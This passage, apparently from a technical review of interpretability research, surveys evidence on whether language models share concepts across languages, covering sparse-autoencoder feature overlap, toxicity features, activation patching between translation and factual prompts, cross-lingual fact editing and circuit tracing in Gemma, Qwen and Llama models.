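The method needs no trained classifier. A feature counts as active on a text if it fires at any position, however weakly. The team scored each feature by the difference between two rates:

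$$\Delta_f = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{harmless})$$

A feature active on 70 percent of toxic texts and 5 percent of harmless ones scores 0.65. The team selected the highest-scoring features at each layer, up to ten, and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active.

In English, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90 in both models at the best layers. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that were flagged with the share of flagged texts that were toxic. Because half of the test texts were toxic, a rule that flagged every text would score 0.67.

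The team then found the top ten features in each language and compared the lists. Overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and much lower between distant ones. It peaked in the middle layers of both models, as Anthropic reported for Haiku, and was somewhat higher and more stable in the larger model.

Features found in English detected toxic text well in Russian and French, but considerably worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Results were better and more consistent in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the best layers were also deeper. Amharic is probably rare in the training data, but rarity can hardly explain the result for Chinese in a model developed by Alibaba, a Chinese company. The features may partly track offensive words and phrases that have no close Chinese equivalent, or the kinds of text labelled as toxic may differ between languages.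 The Qwen Team concludes that toxicity features are neither fully independent of language nor specific to one.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found a similar rise with depth for features related to harmful and harmless requests in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Jaccard overlap between languages was below 0.1 in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. The models differed in the late layers. Qwen's overlap peaked there rather than in the middle layers, reaching 0.52 between Arabic and Russian for harm features.

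In the late layers of all three models, English had the least overlap with other languages, at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. A test that starts from English, like the Qwen Team's, may therefore understate how much other languages share with each other.

### The same sentence in three languages

Karne designed a more controlled test using 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian and Serbian, with Serbian in both its Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one Serbian alphabet into the other, so the two versions differ only in script. Each version also has a paraphrase and, for comparison, an unrelated sentence of similar length. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary.

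Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence. Karne used the smaller Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which have about 16,000 features per layer. The table gives the Jaccard overlap averaged over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
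| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

A typical text had about 22 active features at a middle layer, so an overlap of 0.39 means that the two texts share roughly 12 features, compared with 5 for the unrelated pair. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne found the same general pattern in smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama's overlaps were lower.

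Two English sentences with the same meaning have an overlap of only 0.63, which is a more realistic ceiling for translations than 1. On a scale from 0.13 for unrelated sentences to 0.63 for paraphrases, the English–Russian pair is about halfway. This estimate is rough, because two unrelated English sentences would probably overlap more than an unrelated English and Russian pair. It suggests that much of the content is common to both languages, but a substantial part is not.

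These numbers can't be compared directly with Haiku's overlap of up to about 0.3, because Anthropic used a different kind of dictionary and counted every feature that fired anywhere in a paragraph.

### When feature labels fail in Serbian

Researchers usually have a language model write feature labels, such as "airport" or "musical instruments". Karne tested whether labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, remain accurate in other languages.

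The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. Such a feature should also fire on the Serbian version, and Karne counted a miss if it didn't.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
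| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on English paraphrases. They also failed 1.35 times as often on Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script as on the same sentences in Latin script. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

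The selection favours English and Russian because every selected feature had already fired on the English and Russian versions of the sentence. Karne therefore treats the gap between these languages and Serbian as an upper bound. This bias doesn't affect the difference between the two Serbian scripts. Karne suggests that this difference reflects training data, because Serbian text is scarce on the web and less of it is in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

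The labels cause some of the misses. Karne examined 60 missed cases by hand and judged that the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92 percent of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58 percent. In the other cases, the feature must have fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label doesn't cover. A more general feature may also fire in Serbian when a specific one doesn't, so a miss doesn't prove that the model has lost the content.

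The same results are good evidence for shared features. Even at layer 53, these features fired on about 70 percent of the Serbian versions, compared with 4 or 5 percent of unrelated Serbian sentences. The labels overstate how widely a feature applies, but most features respond to the same content in a language not used to select them. They include features for diseases, borders and musical instruments, which are more like Anthropic's bridge feature than features for plurals are.

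### Features that are active on almost any text

Some features fire on a large share of all tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the two most frequently active features in SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, fired on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens and tracked how far into the text a token was. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified others that track parts of speech or promote words with a certain letter. They argue that such features reflect real properties of the model, not errors in training the SAE.

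Features that are active on nearly all text inflate the overlap, because any two texts tend to share them. Suppose an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 50 features. If 15 of these are active on nearly all text and the two texts share another 10 because of their content, the overlap is 25/75 = 0.33. Two unrelated texts that share only the 15 would still have an overlap of 15/85 = 0.18. After removing the 15 from both sets, the overlap between the translations is 10/60 = 0.17.

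Researchers can correct for this by measuring unrelated texts, as Anthropic and Karne did, or by excluding features that are active too often. The Qwen Team's score also helps, since a feature that fires equally often on toxic and harmless texts scores zero. By contrast, Andrylie and colleagues kept only frequently active features, so the 503 shared features they found are very unlikely to include any for particular objects or places.

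An unrelated text is a fair comparison only if it has the same format. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a problem. The most consistent ones fired on punctuation before the answer, on words that introduce the answer (such as "is" in English and "ist" in German), or at the start of a reasoning step. These features are shared across languages, but they respond to a solution's layout. To exclude them, researchers would need to compare solutions that have the same layout but solve different problems.

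### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

An SAE trained mainly on English can make languages look more alike than they are, because it either represents what is specific to another language, such as Chinese, with more general features or leaves it out.

The SAE that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on mostly English text illustrates the second problem. They replaced Llama 3's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained, from 0 percent for deleting the activations to 100 percent for leaving them unchanged. The model kept 93 percent for English and French, 85 percent for Turkish and 81 percent for Chinese, so the SAE left out more of what the model needs to predict Chinese text than English text.

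*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares pairs of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, matched in design and amount of training. In each pair, one SAE was trained on English Wikipedia alone and the other on equal amounts of text in 21 languages. The multilingual SAEs were better for steering the models' output language, clearly in Gemma and slightly in Llama.

The study also found that, at every layer, languages were less distinct in the published Llama Scope dictionaries than in the residual stream, so the dictionaries blurred differences that exist in the model. The study attributes this to both the English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs. It measured steering and distinctness but did not count shared features, so it doesn't establish how much overlap would change.

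The measurement can also understate overlap. A feature learned mostly from English examples may be tuned to English phrasing and fail to fire on a rare language, even if the model represents the same content there. This could explain some of the misses in Serbian. The best control for both biases is to train the same SAE on balanced text and report how well it reconstructs each language. If overlap falls with the balanced dictionary, the English one had merged or omitted features of other languages.

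### The size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries tend to reduce overlap, because features split. Karne repeated the comparisons with dictionaries of 262,000 features, 16 times as many as before. Overlap fell in every comparison, but the order of the comparisons and the pattern across layers hardly changed. Dictionary size therefore affects the value of 0.39 but not the finding that meaning survives translation.

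A larger dictionary can also reveal rare concepts that a smaller one misses, and some of these may be shared across languages. Researchers can check for both effects by measuring feature overlap at several dictionary sizes, both between translations and between paraphrases in one language. Splitting should lower the overlap between paraphrases too, so a drop only between translations would suggest that the new features are more language-specific.

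### Thresholds and token positions

The threshold for treating a feature as active can raise or lower the number of features counted as shared. A low threshold increases overlap between both related and unrelated texts, while a high one makes some shared features seem specific to one language. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 in English and 3 in Serbian is shared at a threshold of 2 but English-only at a threshold of 5.

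In the JumpReLU SAEs Karne used, the median active feature had an activation 1.67 times its threshold, so weak activations were not the main source of overlap. With less sparse dictionaries, in which more features are active at once, the sets became noisier but the comparisons came out in the same order. A researcher using a fixed cutoff could repeat the count at several cutoffs or compare activation strengths directly.

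The choice of tokens matters even more. If a feature counts as active when it fires anywhere in a text, longer texts are more likely to share features. Under this rule, Karne found overlaps close to 1 even for unrelated sentences, which made the measure useless. Averaging activations over all tokens gave results that varied erratically between layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that features could detect toxic text across languages, and it also reports that the method of combining tokens and the activation threshold had a large effect.

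Some of the features active at the last token may respond to punctuation, because most written sentences end in a full stop. Unrelated sentences usually end the same way, so they are a suitable baseline for this too. Anthropic and the Qwen Team both counted features that fired anywhere in a text, so their results depend on the comparison with unrelated or harmless texts.

### Shared features with little effect

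A feature can pass all of these checks and still contribute little to what the model does. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested features that seem to start a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They looked for features that were often active in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either Chinese or English. In each model, 22 features met their criteria in all four.

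The researchers then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, at the end of the prompt. They measured the results with COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. If a feature helps to start a translation, doubling it should improve the score and removing it should lower it. Only one of the 22 features in each model consistently had both effects. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Doubling it also improved translation in all 23 language combinations they tested, including some without English.

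More than one of these 22 features probably matters. Removing another feature in Gemma 3 lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, so the model clearly depends on it. It failed the test because doubling it also lowered the score, which suggests it does not act as a switch for translation. Other features may have had little effect because the model had substitutes for them. Even so, most of the 22 had only small or inconsistent effects, so a count of features that recur across languages can greatly overstate how many serve the same function in each.

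## Moving activations between languages to test whether concepts are shared

Activation patching tests which representations a model uses, and it doesn't require a dictionary of features. If a model represents the concept of a lemon the same way in every language, a vector copied from a run on German text should also work when inserted into a run on a French prompt.

### Patching a translation prompt

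Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts with different concepts and different languages. The source prompt asks for the German word "Buch" (book) in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word "citron" (lemon) in Chinese. Each prompt starts with five worked examples and ends with an opening quotation mark where the answer should go. The experiment has four steps:

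1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the residual-stream vector at the final quotation mark after layer $j$.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, and after layer $j$ replace the vector at its final quotation mark with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, then record the probabilities of "libro" and "limone" (Italian for book and lemon) and of "书" and "柠檬" (the Chinese equivalents).
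4. Repeat for every layer.

The table shows which answer was most probable, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Information in the copied vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing specific to the source task |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The output language, but not the concept |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

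"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model combined the output language of one prompt with the concept of the other, so the instruction to answer in Italian must reach the final position before the concept does. The middle phase was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept at layers that are closer together.

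This doesn't yet show that the concept is independent of language. Llama 2 might represent "citron" as a specifically French concept and then translate it from French into Italian.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses. If concept and language are independent, the model needs one output step for each language. If they are entangled, it needs a separate translation step for each pair of source and target languages, or 90 steps instead of 10 for ten languages.

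To tell the hypotheses apart, the researchers patched the word itself, at the last token of "citron", from layer $j$ to the end of the model. A vector for "book" from a single source prompt made the model answer "书" when the patch began at any layer up to 15. Both hypotheses allow this. They then averaged the vectors for "book" from several prompts, which translated it from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If concept and language simply add up, the average over $k$ prompts is

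$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging activations across languages preserves the concept $z_C$ and blends only the languages. If they are entangled, the average mixes language-specific concepts, and a step that translates French into Chinese should work poorly on it.

The averaged vector worked better than the single one. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the variety of languages. Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. When averaged vectors were inserted into a prompt that asked for a definition, Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as close to a dictionary's as when it was given the word itself, so the vector contains more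 than a cue for the next token.

The result is strong evidence against a separate translation step for every pair of languages, but it leaves two other possibilities open. First, a concept's vector could have a part that is specific to one language:

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + e_{C,\ell}$$

Here $e_{C,\ell}$ is the part specific to concept $C$ in language $\ell$. Averaging across languages would largely cancel these parts, so the experiment shows that a usable common part exists, but not how much lies outside it. A model that uses English as a pivot would also pass the test. If it had already converted "Buch" and its Russian equivalent into an English-like "book", the average would be a clean English "book".

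Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways. They tested simple nouns that are easy to picture, but no words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Why the average sometimes translates better

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. For most language pairs, the averaged vectors gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, even early in training. A model can evidently form shared concepts before it has finished learning the individual languages.

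Native speakers also checked the outputs and found that some of the gains were not better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged vector it wrote "attorney", which the dataset expected. It also translated "tour" as "tower" instead of copying the French word. Averaging had removed an ambiguity that exists only in French, so the vector for "avocat" must contain something specific to that language, which is an example of $e_{C,\ell}$.

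Körner and colleagues also took vectors from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the model strictly pivoted through English, these should be the purest concept vectors available and work best for every output language. For Chinese and Russian output, they did no better than averages that excluded English, and sometimes did worse. This is evidence against a strict pivot, but it is not decisive, because an average over dozens of prompts also contains less noise than a vector from a single prompt.

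The gains from averaging were largest when the model answered in English, smaller in Chinese and smallest in Russian. So even if the concept is shared across languages, the model is better at expressing it in some than in others.

### Facts instead of words

Translating a noun is an unusually simple task. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched vectors between factual prompts in ten languages, using XGLM 7.5B, EuroLLM 9B and mT5. They always copied the vector at the last position of an English prompt into a prompt in another language.

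Suppose an activation vector is copied from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt for the official language of France. In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, such a patch often produces the Spanish word for Paris. The English vector supplies the relation (capital of), while the Spanish prompt still determines the output language. If the Spanish prompt is for the capital of Germany, a patch at a slightly later layer often produces "Berlin" in English. The vector at that layer also contains the output language, but the country still comes from the Spanish prompt.

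These results favour shared representations, because a relation from an English prompt works on a country from a Spanish one. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the models represent subjects and relations largely independently of language, but that retrieving the answer is specific to the output language. In mT5, which has a different architecture, the relation and the language arrived at similar layers, so they couldn't separate the two.

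Fierro and colleagues describe their order, relation first and language second, as the reverse of what Dumas and colleagues found. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because a relation specifies what the model should look up, whereas the concept in a translation prompt is the thing it looks up. In both studies, the output language reaches the final position before the content of the answer does.

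### Four donors for one patch

The vector copied in a successful patch may contain the concept along with an instruction to write in English, or a general signal that helps the model do the task. Qian and Scherrer designed *Language Defaults Before Content* to separate these components.

In one experiment, researchers looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, the model might translate a sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer and only for the first generated token. They tested 22 pairs of translation directions and compared four sources for the vector, which they call donors.

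| Donor | Where the vector comes from | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The successful run on the same sentence | The sentence's content and anything else in the run |
| Shuffled | The successful run on a different sentence | Everything except the right content |
| Mean | The average of all successful runs, rescaled to normal length | Only what successful runs have in common |
| Mean difference | The average successful vector minus the average failing one | A single direction, added to the existing vector |

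The first three donors replace the failing run's vector, while the last works as a steering vector.

If all four donors have the same effect, that effect can't depend on the sentence's content. If only the matched donor works, the moved activations must have carried that content.

### English first, then content, then the target language

Qian and Scherrer worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. In six of the 22 pairs, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. They scored the patched outputs against the English reference with chrF++, which measures overlapping characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Before layer 15, patching had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. The two averaged donors did slightly better, and between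 68 and 94 percent of the outputs were in English.

A vector from a different sentence switched the model to English just as well as one from the same sentence. Adding one fixed direction also switched it. That direction cannot be an English translation of the sentence, because it is the same for every sentence. This strengthens the lens evidence that English is a default rather than a pivot.

Content became transferable one layer later. In seven pairs, both runs had the same target language, so the patch could raise the score only by improving the content. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with 0.4 at layer 16.

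The contrast was sharper on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with the same passages in many languages. The researchers took questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy in the weaker language rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy stayed at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

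These numbers are better evidence of when the content arrives than of what form it takes. The patched position comes directly before the answer, which is one of the letters A to D in every language, so by layer 17 the vector might contain little more than "B". Consistent with this, the patched model repeated the successful run's own choice 80 percent of the time. The translation results are less open to this objection, although the vector there may mostly encode how the translation should begin.

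When the successful run's target was a language other than English, the switch generally came later, at layers 22 to 24, and was often incomplete. At best, 44 percent of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12 percent from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 percent from Ukrainian to Russian. The claim that the model settles on a specific target near layer 24 therefore rests partly on a small number of successful switches, though the logit lens gave similar timings. The low rates are not surprising, because the prompt still names the original target language and contains five examples in it. Changing the first token would also have no effect when the Swedish and Nynorsk translations begin with the same word, as they may sometimes do.

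Dumas and colleagues found that the output language was fixed before the concept. The apparent conflict with this late stage may come from their source prompt, which had Italian as its output language. In Gemma, widely used languages in Latin script switched at about the same layers as English, so Italian probably belongs with the early signal.

### Replications in Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two larger models from other developers.

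| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
| Content transfers | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| Specific target language | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled when content transfers (chrF++) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Final-layer reading accuracy, matched and shuffled | 0.87 and 0.27 | 0.99 and 0.25 | 0.98 and 0.23 |

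The order is the same in all three models, and content always follows the switch to English by one layer. The stages are least distinct in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a small advantage of 0.7 points at layer 13. The researchers claim only that the order is general, since the exact layers vary between models.

### A causal signal that sparse features miss

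Having found a direction that switches Gemma to English, Qian and Scherrer asked whether a few SAE features could account for it. They used the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 262,000 features per layer. For each layer, they measured how much of the direction $r$ one can rebuild from the 50 most relevant feature directions, the columns of $X$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_\beta \lVert r - X\beta \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

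A value of 1 means that the features rebuild the direction exactly. The average was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. The features described the direction worst at the layers where it changed the output language. Doubling the number of features to 100 raised the value at layer 15 only to 0.54.

The researchers then tried to switch the output to English using features alone. They added features for English, removed those for the original target language, or did both. The share of outputs in English stayed between 0 and 5 percent, the same as without any intervention. The matched, mean and mean-difference donors had raised it to between 76 and 97 percent. Neither quadrupling the strength of the intervention nor using a smaller dictionary helped.

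Closely related languages showed the opposite pattern. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95 percent of the direction that separates Swedish from Nynorsk, or Russian from Ukrainian, but changing features selected for these languages did not change the output language. This is weak evidence against the features, because even replacing the entire vector with the matched donor switched only 6 to 7 percent of outputs at these layers, compared with 0 to 3 percent without a patch. The languages are easy to distinguish from the activations at that position, but the model must determine which one to output elsewhere, perhaps from several positions together.

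Studies that rely on features alone can therefore go wrong in two ways. A researcher who lists the features at layer 24 might conclude that they determine whether Gemma writes Swedish or Nynorsk, even though changing them there has no effect. A researcher who lists the features at layer 15 could miss a signal that switches most outputs to English. Anthropic's overlap measurements on translated paragraphs are vulnerable to both errors. Its antonym swaps are less vulnerable because they changed features and produced the expected answers.

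The negative result for English is only as reliable as the SAEs' reconstructions. The SAEs reproduced 90 to 96 percent of the last-token vector in Gemma, measured by length, but only 45 to 73 percent in Qwen and 26 to 55 percent in Llama. The feature interventions also failed in Qwen, but that failure is weak evidence given the reconstruction error. The researchers did not attempt the interventions in Llama.

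Sparse features can control the output language in other settings. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed a single feature at one layer of Gemma 2 2B or 9B while the model continued an English text. The output switched to the target language (Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French) in up to 90 percent of cases. This result may differ from Qian and Scherrer's because they steered towards English rather than away from it. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues found clear marker features for most languages but hardly any for English. If English is a model's default output language, there may be no compact English feature to add.

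Features also tracked the arrival of content quite well in Gemma. Qian and Scherrer removed from the matched vector the features active in fewer than 90 percent of a pair's successful runs, leaving the ones that most sentences share. This raised the score of the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and 18.5 at layer 28. Removing randomly chosen features gave a lower score at every layer. So the dictionary separated a sentence's content from what sentences have in common, even though it did not capture most of the switch to English.

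### Patching between models trained separately

A successful patch between languages might seem to prove that the model learned to share concepts by training on several languages together. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with small models that had each been trained on a single language. The models have no parameters in common, so a vector from the English model is in the wrong coordinates for the German one. The researchers therefore fitted a rotation $W$ that maps English vectors $X$ onto German vectors $Y$ for the same sentences:

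$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2$$

The next experiment applied the rotation to a new task, replacing the vector for a country in a German prompt about capitals with a rotated English vector for another country. This made the other country's capital more probable in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent when the replacement came from the German model itself. Across five languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rotated vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases. Random vectors succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors less often. The measure is lenient, since any rise in the probability of the new capital counts as a success.

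Models can evidently arrive at similar arrangements of concepts simply because different languages describe the same world. Similarity measures that ignore rotation therefore can't show that a multilingual model uses one set of concepts. Patching inside a single model is a stricter test. Dumas and colleagues copied vectors between languages without rotating them, so Llama 2 must represent the concepts they tested in largely the same coordinates across languages.

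### Editing a fact in one language

The strongest contrary evidence comes from changing a model's parameters instead of its activations. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* that a model could answer a question correctly in English and Hindi because it learned the fact separately in each language. To test this, they edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another. If a model stores Alan Turing's birthplace once, editing it to "Paris" in English should also change the answer in Hindi.

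The researchers compiled about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, and tested six models with 7 billion parameters. In each language, they edited 500 facts that the model got right. They measured consistency as the proportion of facts the model got right in one language that it also got right in another, and sharing as the proportion of successful edits that carried over to another language.

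BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, had the highest averages for languages with different scripts, at 36 percent consistency but with only 8.4 percent of edits carrying over. Between languages that share a script, Mistral 7B reached 54.7 percent consistency, and 37.6 percent of its edits carried over. Models were more consistent between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic ones, but edits carried over better among the Cyrillic ones. Three editing methods gave closely correlated results.

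Sharing between languages with the same script may be partly superficial. "Paris" is spelled the same in English, French and Spanish, so an edit that makes this word more likely could carry over even if the languages don't share a representation of the fact. Sharing across scripts may be higher than measured, because Ifergan and colleagues required an exact match. A model that had learned the edited fact but couldn't spell the new city in Hindi would count as a failure.

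Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used a looser measure on newer models and still found a gap between languages. They edited facts in English and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. With the best-performing method on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate on one set of facts was 97 percent in English, 90 percent in German, 59 percent in Hindi and 58 percent in Chinese.

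They also worked out why edits fail to transfer. The editing methods treat an MLP block as a memory that receives a key, a vector representing the subject of the question, and returns a value. An edit changes the weights so that the English key $k_1$ returns a new value. For a key $k_2$ from another language, one of the methods delivers only a fraction $\alpha$ of that change:

$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

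The matrix $C$ describes the keys that the block normally receives. If the two keys are identical, $\alpha$ is 1 and the whole edit applies. $\alpha$ peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German, but was below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The change needed to correct the answer in another language also pointed mostly in a different direction from the English change.

These findings rule out the idea that every language retrieves a fact with the same key from the same place. They are weaker evidence that the models store facts separately for each language. Verma and colleagues note that the layer a method edits need not be the one where the model stores the fact, and that recall takes several steps. An edit may also override the original fact for one key without removing it. Patching tests vectors that the model computed itself, and Fierro and colleagues used it to find that relations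 and subjects transfer between languages. A model could plausibly share representations of Turing and of birthplaces across languages and still have learned, partly language by language, which city Turing was born in.

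## Tracing multilingual circuits in open models

Patching can show that a vector from one language works in another, but not which features in the vector produce the answer. Anthropic used attribution graphs to identify those features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and since 2025 researchers have built similar graphs for open models. These graphs show the same general layout as Haiku's antonym circuit, with shared features in the middle of the network and language-specific ones near the output. There is less causal evidence for the open models. Researchers have concentrated on one of the three swaps tested in Haiku, the change of language, with mixed success.

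### Basketball and Spanish in Gemma 2

Hanna and colleagues tried their circuit-tracer software on the Spanish prompt *Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al* ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma 2 2B continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). They drew the graph with the Gemma Scope transcoders and sorted the main features by hand into groups for playing, sports, basketball and "Spanish / non-English text". In the published graph, the basketball features begin in the early layers at "Jordan" and appear again at the last word. All 13 language features are at the last word, in the final third of the layers. As in Haiku, one path seems to carry the content of the answer and another its language.

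To test the language path, the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original activation at every position and let the model continue the text. Its normal continuation was "baloncesto en la NBA". With the Spanish features suppressed, it stayed on the topic of basketball but switched to English, writing "basket for the Boston Celtics".

This is close to the direct test of the English default that the Haiku study lacked, and Gemma did fall back on English. However, the group's label suggests some of the features mark any text that isn't English. If so, reversing their sign pushes the model towards English, and setting them to zero would have been a fairer test. The first word, "basket", is also ambiguous, since it isn't the English name of the sport. The result also comes from only one continuation of one prompt.

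The experiment is only indirect evidence that the basketball features are shared. A direct check would compare them with the features active on the same sentence in English.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes an outside user's tests of similar circuits at higher strengths. The English circuit for Jordan still worked at twice its normal strength. The Arabic one worked at normal strength but broke at double, although an Arabic circuit for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double. At three times normal strength or more, the Arabic prompts produced German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words, such as "gegen" and "contra". The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that some of Gemma's language features mark non-English text in general.

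The software's developers also used it to study multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) include a Gemma graph for the French antonym prompt used with Haiku in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The graph has only a caption, so it adds little evidence. Overall, they report that the replications have reproduced many of the original findings, with some missing pieces and some components that nobody can interpret.

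### The antonym task in nine languages

Researchers at Transluce and Stanford repeated the antonym study on a larger scale in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used 54 prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, including Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. They traced individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so there was no reconstruction error.

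For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's leading answers. They then checked whether these contributions, written $\text{Attr}_v$ for neuron $v$, depended on the word in the question:

$$\text{AUROC}(v) = P\big(\text{Attr}_v(x^+) > \text{Attr}_v(x^-)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is a random prompt about, say, "hot", and $x^-$ is a random prompt about another word. A score of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A score of 1 means it contributed more on every "hot" prompt than on any prompt about another word.

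One neuron in layer 16 scored 1 for "hot". Each language has one "hot" prompt, so the neuron must have contributed more for "hot" in all nine languages than for any other word in any language. A neuron in layer 14 scored 1 for temperature, covering both "hot" and "cold", and another in the same layer scored 1 for size. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will turn up some false matches, but the chance that a given neuron gets a perfect score for one word by luck is about one in five billion.

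These scores are better evidence of sharing than counts of active features, because they measure contributions to the answer. However, the contributions are estimates from a simplified, linear version of the model, and the researchers report no swaps on this task.

The arrangement by layer also resembles Haiku's. Tens of neurons tracked the word or the attribute (size, speed or temperature). The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the attribute neurons were only in the middle layers. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language, and these occurred throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers.

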